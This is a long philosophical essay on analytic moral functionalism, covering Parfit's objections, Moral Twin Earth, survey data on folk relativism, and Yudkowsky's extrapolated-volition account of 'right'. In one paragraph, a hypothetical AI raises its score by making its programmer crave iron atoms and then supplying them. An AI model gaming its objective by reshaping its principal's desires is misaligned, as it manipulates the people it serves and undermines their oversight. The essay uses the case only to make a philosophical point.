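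His confidence may come partly from the word "normative". Finlay distinguishes calling a judgement normative from calling a fact normative. On one common view, a judgement is normative if it is about a normative fact. A fact cannot be normative in that sense, because facts are not about anything. "She ought to jump" is obviously a different sort of sentence from "jumping would save her life", but it is much less obvious that no descriptive sentence, however long, could state the same fact as the first.

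To bridge this difference, Parfit's defenders could add that understanding a normative word reveals the nature of the property it stands for. Anyone who understood "wrong" could then tell, by reflection alone, that wrongness was not a descriptive property. But this premise is very controversial, and it is undermined by the fact that people who use "know" perfectly well cannot tell, just by understanding the word, what knowledge consists in.

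In *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson argues in the other direction. He imagines someone who sees that an act will kill many people and save nobody, but thinks that what really matters is an extra property that only ethical words can pick out. Jackson finds it hard to take this person seriously. Non-naturalists can fairly answer that the killing makes the act wrong, and that its wrongness is the further fact that people have decisive reason not to do it. So non-naturalists don't have to care about the extra property instead of the victims.

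This makes the normativity objection depend mainly on facts about reasons. If a normative fact must give every rational agent a reason, whatever that agent cares about, it is much harder to see how a descriptive fact could be one. But Jackson and Pettit's definition does not assume that moral facts must do this. Without that assumption, the objection rests on a strong intuition that normative and descriptive facts are different kinds of fact. Many people share this intuition, and a theory that respects it has an advantage, but some identities that people now accept once seemed just as strange.

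### The triviality objection

In his other objection, Parfit supposes that a naturalist has shown that being right is the same property as maximising happiness. "Acts that maximise happiness are right" would then seem to tell us only that acts with a certain property have that property, but utilitarians surely meant to tell people something more important.

Attila Tanyi examines a form of the objection that concerns practical reasoning. A nurse might notice that a drug would relieve a patient's pain and conclude that she ought to give it to him. If the fact that she ought to give it to him is just the fact that it would relieve his pain, her conclusion repeats her premise, and she has not reasoned her way to anything. This is particularly awkward for Jackson and Pettit because they answered Hume with a premise that adds no new facts, and Parfit objects that a moral conclusion should add one.

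Jackson replied in "In Defence of Reductionism in Ethics", a chapter in Peter Singer's 2017 edited volume of essays on Parfit. As Sepielli explains in *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a review of the volume, Jackson thinks that when people learn which natural property a moral property is, they learn which natural property best fills a role in folk morality. This can take a lot of work and is easy to get wrong. A detective who finds out that the butler is the murderer learns that the butler did what the murderer did, even though the two are one person. Similarly, someone who finds out that maximising happiness is rightness learns that it fits all the clauses about what is right. In the argument about Ann, this information is in line 2, and nobody could get it from line 1.

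Peter Railton gives a similar answer in the same volume. The concept of heat has a "job description", which includes melting solids, turning liquids into gases and causing certain sensations. Physicists discovered what does this job. Railton thinks that "most reason to do" has a job description too, made up of its special place in deliberation and some clear examples of its use.

This explains how a true identity can be informative, but Parfit wanted more than information. According to Sepielli, Parfit thought that whether a claim is trivial depends on what exists, not on which concepts people use. On Parfit's view, a moral claim is substantive only if it ascribes an irreducibly normative property. Naturalists don't believe in such properties, so they have to conclude that moral claims are either false or not substantive.

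Parfit's *Responses* (2017) distinguishes facts in a worldly sense from facts in a propositional sense. Roughly, "the glass contains water" and "the glass contains H2O" state the same worldly fact but different propositional facts, because someone can learn one without the other. Parfit could therefore allow that people learn something from Jackson's identities and still object that what they learn is not normative. The detective learns who committed the crime, but Parfit might say that, on Jackson's account, the nurse learns only that a property fits a set of clauses and still doesn't know what to do.

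Jackson can answer that if the clauses define "ought", finding out that an act has the property that fits them *is* finding out that one ought to do it. Anyone who demands a further normative fact is assuming that the definition is wrong. This reply is legitimate, but it will satisfy only those who already find the definition believable.

Parfit also discussed Jackson in a chapter of *On What Matters* called *Jackson's Non-Empirical Normative Truths* (2017). As the title indicates, Jackson holds that people can know the basic connections between descriptive and moral facts without experiment. This would be a problem for a naturalist who defines natural facts as those that people can investigate only empirically, but Jackson does not define them that way.

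Most of the contributors who discuss the triviality objection reject it, and Sepielli takes this to be the consensus among philosophers. He mostly agrees, but he regrets that nobody in the volume tried to make Parfit's criterion more attractive, and he suggests a way to do so. Nothing matters in a world without value, and a substantive moral truth should be able to rescue us from the thought that nothing matters. But a naturalist who identifies values with things already in the world adds nothing to it, so the identification can't make anything matter if nothing did before.

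The weak point in Sepielli's suggestion is its assumption that the world was without value to begin with. A complete description of a town might never use the word "bachelor" even though the town has bachelors. Likewise, if Jackson is right, a complete description of the world that uses no moral words leaves out only those words. Sepielli's suggestion explains why people find the triviality objection moving, but it gives Jackson no independent reason to accept Parfit's criterion.

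Parfit later became more conciliatory. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *On What Matters, Volume III*, he held in his earlier volumes that nothing would matter unless naturalism was fundamentally mistaken. In the third volume he admitted that he had misunderstood some of his opponents and announced that he and Railton had resolved their main disagreements. They did this by using "property" in a thin sense, in which different descriptions can pick out different properties without adding anything to what exists. In that sense wrongness could differ from every property that people describe in other words, and Jackson could accept this with little change to his view by treating such properties as concepts under another name.

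This concession weakens Parfit's case considerably. As a "Non-Realist Cognitivist", he could hardly complain that Jackson had left out part of reality. Non-naturalists who believe in distinctive moral facts are better placed to press the objection. For example, David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, in their half of *Naturalism and Normativity*, hold that normative facts are their own kind of fact and that Jackson's conception of properties is unsuitable for discussing them. But Jackson defends that conception with the argument from supervenience, and these critics still have to explain why supervenience holds.

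## Whether different speakers mean the same by "right"

If Jackson can answer Moore and Parfit, and the role of "right" in a theory does give the word a descriptive meaning, then people who accept different theories may mean different things by it. Robinson illustrates this with two people who argue about whether their room has a sofa. One thinks that a sofa must have arms and a back, while the other counts a divan as a sofa. Each is correct by his own definition, so their dispute is merely verbal. If arguments about euthanasia were like this, what each side says could be true.

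Jackson and Pettit accept that it would matter if speakers meant different things by "right". They want moral disagreements to be about more than words, and they don't think people can ensure this just by intending to use words as others do. That intention can fail, and some speakers don't have it. Hardly any English speaker intends "morally good" to mean the same as the Croatian "moralno dobro", yet English and Croatian speakers can presumably disagree about what is morally good.

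People can also agree without understanding much. Someone who hears that a boxer lost "on a TKO" can accept this without knowing what a TKO is, but she agrees only that he lost in whatever way boxing fans have in mind. That sort of agreement would not satisfy people who are arguing about abortion. Moral functionalists therefore need people's folk moralities to overlap enough to give moral words a shared meaning.

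### Moral Twin Earth

In three papers from the early 1990s, Horgan and Timmons argued that some naturalists cannot explain how two communities could disagree about morality. They adapted a thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes and oceans seems just like water and is called "water", but has the chemical composition XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same there as at home, and would change their minds once they analysed the liquid. If a visitor says "water is H2O" and a local says "water is not H2O", both are telling the truth, so they do not disagree.

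On Moral Twin Earth, people call acts "right" and "wrong", argue about which are which, and act on their conclusions, much as people do here. But their use of these words responds to different properties than ours does. In the version in *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023), Earthlings' use of "wrong" responds to whether an act reduces overall utility, while Twin Earthlings' use responds to whether it violates a constraint such as Kant's categorical imperative.

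Horgan and Timmons first argued against Richard Boyd, a synthetic naturalist who held that a moral word refers to the natural properties that causally regulate its use, as H2O regulates the use of "water". On his theory, an Earthling and a Twin Earthling who argue about a trolley problem mean different things by "wrong", so they don't really disagree. Horgan and Timmons thought it much more natural to say that the two mean the same by "wrong" and disagree about what is wrong. In *Good on Twin Earth*, Geoffrey Sayre-McCord calls their argument a serious challenge to views like his own, which combine cognitivism with a refusal to give analytic definitions.

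Analytic descriptivists define moral terms, and Jackson does not say that causes alone determine what "wrong" refers to. In *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009), Horgan and Timmons argued that his view still faces the Moral Twin Earth objection. They think critics can adapt the objection to almost any naturalist form of moral realism.

To adapt the thought experiment to Jackson, suppose the two planets differ in their mature folk moralities, the theories they would hold after reflection. Maximising happiness fills the "right" place in Earth's mature theory, and complying with certain duties fills it in Twin Earth's. Both communities have reflected as carefully as they can, and in both, people who believe an act is right tend to do it. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling then consider pushing a man in front of a tram to save five others. The Earthling calls this right,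 and the Twin Earthling says it is not.

By Jackson's definition, the Earthling says that the act has the property that fills the "right" place in Earth's theory, while the Twin Earthling says that it lacks the property that fills that place in a different theory. Both may be correct. Yet if they stood together on the bridge, they would seem to have a real disagreement about whether pushing the man was right.

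Jackson could reply that "right" means the same on both planets because the two communities share a more general theory, made up of the clauses they both accept. But this reply faces Hatzimoysis's objection about weak theories, since the shared clauses could not determine whether rightness is maximising happiness or complying with duties.

*The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* finds a similar difficulty in a popular defence of Boyd. According to this defence, both communities are talking about whatever satisfies important human needs, and their moral codes are two ways of satisfying them, just as a diet of potatoes, maize and game and a diet of rice, fish and greens can both be nutritious. The communities therefore share a subject. But if both codes satisfy human needs perfectly, the communities could still disagree about the man on the bridge even under ideal conditions, and the shared subject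 would not show that either was mistaken.

### Jackson and Pettit's two answers

In their 2023 chapter, Jackson and Pettit ask how moral words can have shared meanings when people disagree so much, and they give an optimistic answer and a pessimistic one. They do not discuss Moral Twin Earth.

The optimistic answer is that people will end up agreeing on most of the important clauses. Kantians or utilitarians may eventually write the books that reconcile their theory with everyone's considered judgements. Jackson and Pettit point out that many ethicists must share some of this optimism, because they publish books and give talks in the hope of convincing others. Jackson went further in a 1998 passage that Robinson quotes, where he took the expectation of convergence to be part of folk morality itself, since it explains why people bother to argue.

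This is weak evidence that convergence will happen. A philosopher can hope to change some people's minds about eating meat without expecting everyone to accept the same moral theory. Convergence among human beings would also not answer Horgan and Timmons, who need only the possibility of a community that converges on a different theory. Jackson could add that the two planets should debate each other before anyone calls their theories mature. This would help if they then agreed, but the definition does not guarantee that they would.

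The pessimistic answer is that reflection may leave people with several consistent theories that only partly agree. "Right" would then have slightly different meanings for people who accept different theories. Jackson and Pettit think the meanings would be similar enough for real disagreement on many issues, but admit that some apparent disagreements would be merely verbal. They describe this as a drawback that we may have to accept.

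Robinson thinks the problem is worse than this suggests. In 1998 Jackson said that if people did not converge, his account would apply separately to each "moral community", a group that would converge on one mature theory. Nobody today knows which communities there would be or which one they would belong to. So if people's future communities determine what they mean now, nobody can tell whether any particular moral argument is real or verbal. If people do not yet belong to a definite community, their words may instead be vague on the questions that would divide the communities, which probably include the ones people disagree about most deeply today.

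Jackson and Pettit also reply that every theory of moral language faces the question of whether speakers mean the same thing by their moral words. Words have their meanings contingently, and someone compiling a Croatian dictionary has to find out how Croatian speakers use their words. An expressivist must check that other people use "good" to express the same attitude she does. A follower of Moore must check that other people's words pick out the same non-natural property as hers, which may be much harder.

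They are right that everyone faces this question, but an expressivist and Jackson answer it differently for Moral Twin Earth. An expressivist finds that the Twin Earthlings' "wrong" expresses disapproval and guides action, as ours does, so she can say that the two words mean the same. Jackson finds two different moral theories, so he has to say that the words differ in meaning. At least one rival of moral functionalism can therefore avoid this awkward result.

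### Whether to trust the intuition

Some critics accept that the two communities only seem to disagree. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) discusses several philosophers who recommend this response. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, offers a more general reason to distrust the intuition that the communities disagree. Horgan and Timmons ask English speakers about a language that nobody speaks, whereas linguists study a language by looking at how its competent speakers use it and which uses they find acceptable.

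Dowell thinks this also separates their case from Putnam's. Someone who refuses to call XYZ "water" is using her own word, and her use of it may be evidence of what it means. Someone who considers Moral Twin Earth has to judge whether a foreign word means the same as one of hers, which she doesn't need to be able to do to speak English well. For example, a person who can talk about elms need not know which similarities in use would make a word in an unfamiliar language mean "elm".

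The way children learn language supports this. According to research that Dowell cites, the average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many from a single encounter. Children also learn moral words early, so if understanding "right" required being able to compare it with words in imaginary languages, small children would need the skills of a field linguist.

This is a good reason to give the intuition less weight, but Jackson cannot accept all of Dowell's argument. She uses the same evidence against a view she attributes to him, that competent speakers implicitly know what it takes for a word to apply in any situation. A blind child may recognise water by its taste and feel, and a sighted child who lives by the ocean may recognise it in another way, yet they can talk to each other about water. Dowell recommends a theory, based on the work of the philosopher Ruth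 Millikan, on which a word refers to whatever has made its continued use worthwhile. If that theory is true of moral words, speakers can mean the same by them without sharing a folk morality, and moral functionalists are wrong about what gives the words their meaning.

The same intuition arises within English. In another of Robinson's dialogues, one speaker says that euthanasia violates his "entire concept of what's right", which holds life sacred. The other says that according to his concept, what is right is what maximises well-being while respecting values such as autonomy. Each has told the other that their concepts differ, yet they still seem to disagree. Because both speak English, Dowell's doubts about imaginary languages do not explain this case away.

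### What people say in experiments

Philosophers have usually assumed that ordinary people think at least one side in a moral disagreement must be wrong. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tested this in *Folk Moral Relativism* with 223 philosophy students at Baruch College. The students read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, a classmate judges the act wrong and someone else judges it permissible.

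The researchers varied who this other person was, and assigned each student at random to one version. The students then rated their agreement with the claim that at least one of the two must be wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Who judges the act permissible? | Average agreement that at least one must be wrong |
|---|---|
| A fellow student | 5.4 |
| A member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture | 4.4 |
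| An extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons | 3.2 |

The same study with 151 students in Singapore produced a similar pattern. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people reject relativism, but Sarkissian and colleagues think this was because participants imagined people much like themselves.

The extraterrestrials differ somewhat from Twin Earthlings, whose moral words guide their actions as ours do. Participants may have doubted that creatures devoted to pentagons were making moral judgements at all. Opinions also varied widely in every version of the study. Even so, the results make it harder to assume that people will see one side as mistaken when two communities differ deeply. In a later survey with a new design, Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019) found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about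 most or all moral issues.

Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics*, found moral conflicts in which people tend to say that two speakers disagree but that neither has to be saying anything incorrect. This finding matters more for Moral Twin Earth than the ratings in the table do, because Horgan and Timmons infer from the apparent disagreement that the two communities mean the same by their moral words. That inference fails if people can disagree without contradicting each other.

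### Disagreement without a shared meaning

Robinson's own view, ethical quasi-relativism, centres on disagreements of this kind. He holds that two people can have different concepts of right without either being mistaken about the facts or established usage, and that they can still, in a way, disagree. He thinks some of these disputes cannot be resolved, because any standpoint for judging them would already favour one side.

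Robinson does not think that people with different concepts always refer to different things. Someone who believes it is a conceptual truth that water repels fire is still talking about water, and is wrong about it, since magnesium burns under water. The natural kind that people call "water" fixes the word's reference, so everyone refers to the same stuff whatever they believe about it. The rules of Australian football fix the reference of its name in a similar way. The reference of "marriage" is less firmly fixed, and arguments over whether a same-sex union is a real marriage often become arguments about what "marriage" means. Robinson finds nothing in Jackson's account that would keep the reference of "right" the same as people's moral theories change.

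The example of marriage also suggests that an argument about a word can be worth having. Whether a couple count as married affects how the law and other people treat them, so it matters which concept of marriage a society adopts. Similarly, which property people call "wrong" affects whom they blame. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell suggest that many moral disputes are really about which concept to use. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling might therefore be disagreeing about which property should affect whom people blame.

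*Moral Kombat* defends analytic naturalism by arguing that moral disagreement between communities creates no special problem for the view, because people can disagree without meaning the same thing by their words. In its main example, Sonya says that policies promoting gender inequality are wrong and Kano says that they are not, although they seem to agree on all the relevant facts. Their attitudes conflict, but not every difference in attitude is a disagreement. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* notes that if Ben likes vanilla ice cream and Jerry likes another flavour, it is far from clear that they disagree. Sonya and Kano's case is different because they may have to live under the same policies.

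These replies let Jackson accept that people can disagree even when their moral words differ in meaning. But if two people are arguing about which concept to use, something has to make one answer better than the other. One of them might say that we *ought* to use the utilitarian concept, but Twin Earthlings have their own word "ought", so the two sides would mean different things by that word too. If nothing but the speakers' attitudes favours one concept over the other, these disputes are very close to what Stevenson called disagreement in attitude. Moral sentences would still have descriptive truth-conditions, but the most stubborn moral arguments would not be about whether those conditions hold.

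Lewis's idea that some properties are reference magnets would avoid this result. If one such property fixed the reference of "right" on both planets, it would provide the anchor that Robinson could not find, and at least one community would be mistaken. This fits the original intuition best. But someone would have to show that maximising happiness marks a deeper division between actions than complying with duties does, or the reverse. A community might also reflect perfectly and still be wrong about what its own word "right" refers to, which Jackson could hardly accept.

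### Asking each speaker what they mean

Luke Muehlhauser, in the LessWrong post *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, recommends giving up the search for a single meaning. He compares moral disputes with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The tree makes a sound if "sound" means vibrations in the air, but not if it means an experience in someone's mind. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. He sees little hope of finding the one true theory of morality by collecting the platitudes of folk morality, which is roughly what Jackson proposes.

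When someone asks a moral question, Muehlhauser's "austere metaethicist" therefore asks what the person means by it. In one example, the neuroscientist Sam Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism or the northern European welfare state is better, and says that by "better" he means tending to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures. The austere metaethicist answers that the evidence favours the welfare state. In another, the theologian William Lane Craig asks whether we ought to give half our income to efficient charities, by which he means whether a just and loving God would approve. The austere metaethicist replies that there is no such God, so Craig's definition does not connect with reality.

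This method is useful when people are confused about their own terms. For example, Muehlhauser points out that Craig sometimes uses "objective" to mean independent of anyone's opinions and sometimes to mean independent of human opinions. If morality depends on God's approval, it is objective only in the second sense. In that sense, a moral code based on a chimpanzee's preferences would also be objective.

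But moral disputes differ from the dispute about the tree. Suppose the two people in Robinson's euthanasia dialogue stop using the word "right". One says that euthanasia destroys a human life, the other says that it reduces suffering and respects the patient's choice, and each accepts what the other says. If they are the doctors responsible for a dying patient who has asked for help, they still have to decide what to do. Muehlhauser's method removes any confusion about what each of them believes, but it does not settle what they were arguing about. He could reply that they are left with a conflict of aims and not a question with a true answer. That may be correct, but it is a substantial claim about moral disagreement, and asking people to define their terms does not establish it.

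The method also requires people to know what they mean. Muehlhauser imagines a woman, Alex, who wants to do what is right but cannot say exactly what she means by "right". The austere metaethicist tells her that she has not asked a coherent question. An "empathic metaethicist" would instead help her work out which processes in her mind led her to ask it. Muehlhauser thinks nearly everyone is in Alex's position, because he suspects that no definition people offer matches what they intended by a word like "ought". If he is right, the austere metaethicist may correctly answer the question Harris defined but not the one he wanted to ask.

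## Rightness as the result of a fixed computation

Muehlhauser's Alex wants to do what is right but cannot say what she means by the word. Yudkowsky thinks everyone is in this position, but that "right" still has a definite meaning. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), he proposes that the word stands for an enormous calculation that people perform whenever they judge an act but that nobody could write down. The speaker's mind determines what the calculation is, a role that folk morality plays in Jackson's theory.

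### Counting apples

According to *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's view on the explanatory website Arbital, six apples on a table have their number through a logical function, "count the apples on the table". A function is a rule that always gives the same output for the same input. Here the input is the state of the table and the output is six, which isn't written on any of the apples.

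The number of apples on a table is much like what people expect a moral fact to be. Anyone can miscount the apples, and there can be six when nobody is looking. A drug that makes someone see seven does not add an apple, and nobody can change the number while leaving the apples and the table exactly as they are. Yudkowsky thinks rightness is the output of a function like counting, but far larger, that takes a situation as input and gives a verdict. This also explains supervenience, because two acts that are alike in every descriptive respect are the same input and must get the same verdict.

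He introduces the large function with a small one, computed by an imaginary machine that makes plans to save a child from a train. The machine works backwards from outcomes in which the child lives and marks whatever leads to them. If flipping a switch stops the train, pulling a string flips the switch, and pressing a button pulls the string, then the machine marks pressing the button. For this machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". Which acts have that feature is a matter of fact, although the mark is not a physical part of any of them.

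For a human being, "should" stands for a much longer list of considerations. The list includes whether anyone died, how happy people are and whether they control their own lives, as well as the arguments that would change the speaker's mind about what belongs on it.

The comparison with counting is weaker in one respect. People can state the rule for counting apples and check each other's counts, but nobody can state the rule for rightness. Yudkowsky therefore needs another way to say which of countless possible functions the word "rightness" stands for.

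### From a mind to a function

His answer is to extrapolate a person's volition, which means working out what they would want if they were better informed. In Arbital's simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if he knew what you know.

Besides giving a mind more information, Yudkowsky would let it consider more arguments. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a society. Yudkowsky would also give the mind more self-knowledge and some extra self-control. A man who wants the law to ban green shoes might change his mind if he could see how much of his zeal was bitterness towards the people who wear them. The idea of improving minds in these ways began as a proposal about what an advanced AI should aim at,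 in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Arbital treats that proposal separately from the theory of what "right" means.

The theory is easy to state formally. Let b be the speaker's actual mind at the time she speaks, and let E be the process of extrapolation. E takes a mind and returns a function, r, from acts to verdicts:

r = E(b)

When this speaker calls an act right, her claim is true if and only if r classifies the act as right. She cannot carry out E, so she is uncertain how r classifies many acts, just as she might be uncertain of the answer to a long sum.

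This leaves room for moral progress. If a good argument changes her view on eating meat next year, she will have a slightly different mind, b′. But E already took that argument into account, so E(b′) should be the same function as E(b), and she will have learned something about what she meant all along. Arbital excludes changes of mind that do not come from valid arguments, such as those caused by looking at a spinning pattern that hijacks the brain.

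### The pill

Yudkowsky's main test case is a pill that makes people want to kill. If "right" meant "whatever I want", a woman could reason that killing would be fine once she had taken it. His theory blocks this reasoning because, before she takes the pill, her word "right" names r, a function in which the victims count. The pill would give her a new mind, b\*, and perhaps a new function, r\* = E(b\*), but her question was about r.

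| When she speaks | What she says | Function that "right" names | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pill | "If I took the pill, I would want to kill." | None | Yes |
| Before the pill | "If I took the pill, killing would be right." | r | No |
| After the pill | "Killing is right." | r\* | Yes, if r\* approves of killing |

The last row depends on how thoroughly the pill works. If her altered self would reject the new desires on learning where they came from, then E(b\*) is still r, and she is mistaken when she says that killing is right. If the pill has changed everything that E works from, her statement is true, but she means something different by "right".

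A rigid designator is an expression that names the same thing in every possible situation. "Eight" is rigid, but "the number of planets" is not, because it would have named nine if there had been nine planets. In Yudkowsky's theory, "right" is rigid, although we pick out what it names with a non-rigid description, "the function that E returns for the speaker's mind".

Roughly, "right" means "saves lives, makes people happy, gives them control over their lives", and so on through the rest of the list. It has this meaning because the speaker would value those things after extrapolation. Her attitudes explain why the word has its meaning, but they are not part of that meaning. Yudkowsky thereby avoids simple subjectivism, the view that a moral sentence is about the speaker's own approval.

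The philosopher Toby Ord missed this distinction when he summarised the theory as saying that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected the summary in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), using the example of two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", one calculator works out what 2 plus 3 is, and the other works out what it will itself display. The second can never be wrong, because if it displays 7, then 7 is the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks people are like the first calculator. A woman who wonders what she should do is asking, for example, how to keep her friends from harm, not what she will end up deciding.

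He adds the case of an AI system designed to do what its programmer wants. The system scores a future by how much of what the programmer wants it contains and how strongly he wants it. If the programmer mildly wants something scarce, the system can get a higher score by making him crave iron atoms and then supplying plenty of them. Most people would be appalled by this future, even though everyone in it gets what they want. This suggests that "right" does not mean "satisfies whatever desires people have at the time".

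### Lewis's theory with and without "actually"

David Lewis defended a similar view in *Dispositional theories of value*, a 1989 symposium paper. He defines values as things of the appropriate kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) points out in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

One can read the definition in two ways:

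- Without "actually": something is a value in a possible situation if the people there would value it under ideal conditions.
- With "actually": something is a value in any possible situation if we, as we actually are, would value it under ideal conditions.

The readings differ only about situations in which people have different dispositions. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines that a change in the atmosphere alters people's characters so that they approve of torture for fun. Torture for fun would then be acceptable on the first reading but still wrong on the second, because on the second its wrongness depends on what people actually value, before any such change. Vallentyne calls this the problem of "depraved reactions", and Yudkowsky's pill is another version of it.

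Vallentyne argues that the second reading turns the theory into a form of objectivism. He compares wrongness to water, where "water" means whatever has the chemical structure of the stuff that actually flows in our rivers. The rivers help us pick out H2O, but H2O would still be water if it had never flowed in a river. Similarly, people's disapproval may help us pick out a property of acts, such as failing to maximise happiness. Wrongness is then that property, whether or not anyone disapproves of it. The argument assumes that properties which necessarily go together are identical, the principle that Jackson's critics reject and that Vallentyne builds into his definition of an attribute.

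However, rigid designation achieves less than this suggests. The people in the altered atmosphere can add "actually" to their own definition, which makes "torture for fun is right" true in their language. Their statement that torture is "right" in our world is then as true as our statement that it is wrong in theirs. Someone who worried that moral truth depends on what people happen to value can still worry that, with different values, we would have used "right" for something else.

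Yudkowsky accepts this. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that he cannot offer a source of morality outside humanity, and asks why anyone would want one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives this question some force in *Alienation and meta-ethics*, where he observes that on some versions of realism, what people should do might have nothing to do with anything they care about. They might have an overriding obligation to maximise the amount of helium, or to eat a prime number of bricks every other Tuesday. A function that starts from what the speaker values is very unlikely to give verdicts like these. This is an advantage of the theory, but it comes from the same dependence on the speaker's mind that worries its critics.

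### Jackson and the ideal advisers

Arbital lists the theory's closest academic relatives as Jackson's moral functionalism, reflective equilibrium, and the ideal-adviser theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls and Nelson Goodman's method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. Ideal-adviser theories hold, roughly, that what is good for a person is what a better-informed and clearer-thinking version of her would want for her.

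| Theory | Where it starts | How it improves on that | What a moral or evaluative word picks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's | The moral beliefs a community shares | Debate and critical reflection | The property that fills the word's role in the resulting theory |
| Ideal adviser | One person's desires | Full information and clear reasoning | What the improved person would want for the actual one |
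| Yudkowsky's | One speaker's mind | More knowledge, more arguments, more self-knowledge | The function that the improved mind's judgements would follow |

All three theories allow people to be wrong about what is good or right, and all refer to the result of a process that nobody has completed. Yudkowsky's theory differs from Jackson's mainly in that it relies on one person's mind, including values she has never put into words, instead of shared beliefs. He therefore doesn't have to collect the clauses of folk morality or deal with the problem that several properties may fit them.

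But Yudkowsky's account makes it harder to explain how children learn "right" from their parents. Jackson and Pettit can explain this because speakers share the clauses that define the word. A mother does not show her child the function that her own mind would follow after extrapolation, so Yudkowsky has to say that the child comes to mean the same as she does because their minds are sufficiently alike.

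The two theories also make different claims about meaning. Arbital describes rightness as analytically identical to the result of extrapolation, but also calls the theory "more synthetic reductionist than analytic reductionist". The second label applies because nobody can work out the result only by thinking about the word "right", since it depends on facts about the speaker's mind that she would have to discover. This is compatible with analytic descriptivism, because Jackson also holds that we have to investigate to find out which property plays the role of rightness.

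It is less clear that ordinary speakers are committed even to the general link between rightness and extrapolation. According to Arbital, people start with a feeling that certain acts are right and no particular theory of what the feeling is about. Yudkowsky's theory is meant to rescue as much of their thinking as possible, so it looks more like the reforming definitions of Railton and Brandt than an account of what "right" already means. His version therefore supports the description claim less directly than Jackson's does.

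### Whose mind?

The formula r = E(b) uses one person's mind at one moment. If Ann says that abortion is permissible and Bob says that it is wrong, she is talking about E(Ann) and he is talking about E(Bob). They contradict each other only if the two functions are the same, or at least give the same result about abortion.

Yudkowsky hopes that human beings are similar enough for this to be the usual case. If three people find a pie, all three will think of giving each person a third. He thinks people who argue about morality are mostly comparing rough guesses at what they would believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. Those beliefs might be much closer together than their present ones, though he admits they might not be.

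The philosopher Richard Chappell objected that a theory like this is not about morality, because it leaves no room for real moral disagreement. He thought nobody would dispute that Bob's own morality forbids abortion. Yudkowsky replied in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* that people can dispute this, because Bob has no direct access to what his own morality implies. Bob may be wrong about E(Bob), and Ann may be the person who convinces him that he is wrong.

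This is a good reply for most actual disagreements, since neither side knows where extrapolation would lead. It doesn't help with two people who would still disagree after hearing every argument and learning every fact. Such a pair seems possible, and their dispute seems to be a moral one. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) describes this kind of failure to converge as a recurring problem for dispositional theories.

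One remedy is to let b stand for everyone and count an act as right only if every person's function approves of it. Vallentyne considers accounts of this kind, on which an act the judges disagree about is neither permissible nor impermissible. He thinks a few such acts would do little harm, but there might be more than a few. If one of the people who find the pie is a psychopath who wants all of it, his function may never approve of equal shares. Yudkowsky insists that equal shares are fair whatever the psychopath thinks, and expects agreement only among people who are "neurologically intact". Anyone who excludes the psychopath from b on these grounds has to explain what makes a brain intact without mentioning its moral judgements.

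Past speakers raise the same difficulty. Yudkowsky's standard example of moral progress is the abolition of slavery, and he wants to say that people who thought they should enslave defeated enemies were mistaken. They acted wrongly in our sense of "right", but whether they said anything false depends on their own minds. If more knowledge and argument would have turned them against slavery, they misapplied their own word. If nothing would have, "we should enslave them" was true as they meant it. Arguments did help turn later generations against slavery, which is some evidence that the earlier speakers misapplied their word, but the theory does not guarantee that they did.

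### Whether the route matters

Even a single mind may not determine a single function, because extrapolation happens in steps, and an early step can affect which later arguments a person finds convincing.

Clara loves her sister more than she cares about strangers, but she also believes that everyone's suffering matters equally. If she first reads a powerful book about prejudice, she may come to see her love for her sister as one more bias, and then dismiss arguments for loyalty as excuses. If she first reads an equally powerful one about friendship, she may decide that people who weigh everyone equally don't understand love, and then dismiss arguments for impartiality. Either order could leave her with consistent views that she would defend against the other set. If so, there are at least two candidates for E(Clara), and they differ on whether she may save her sister before two strangers.

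Giving Clara more self-control is also problematic, because it strengthens one part of her against another. Arbital acknowledges that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control which.

Yudkowsky could choose one order for the steps, but any choice looks arbitrary, and different orders would give "right" different meanings. He could leave the choice to Clara, but she may have no opinion about which book to read first. A more promising option is to keep only the verdicts that every order produces. Yudkowsky hints at this in *The Meaning of Right* when he says that his present values approximate an ideal morality "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Some moral sentences would then be neither true nor false. This is tolerable if they are few and concern close calls, but nobody can carry out the extrapolation to find out how many there are.

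Carlsmith raises a related doubt about making one's moral views more coherent. He says philosophers usually treat their intuitions as imperfect data and look for the simple principles that best fit them, as a scientist might fit a curve to points. This makes sense if there is an independent truth behind the data, but he asks why anyone would do it if there isn't. Most people are more confident that nobody should torture their family than that their moral views should be consistent. If the two conflicted, their own values would give them little reason to choose consistency.

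Defenders of extrapolation can reply that E should include only steps the person herself would endorse. It could start with changes that hardly anyone would refuse, such as thinking about a hard decision after a good night's sleep, and take riskier steps later. It could even periodically consult an unaltered copy of her and give the copy a veto. These safeguards would make Clara less likely to end up with values that horrify her now. But they would not make the two routes converge, because she might endorse every step of either one.

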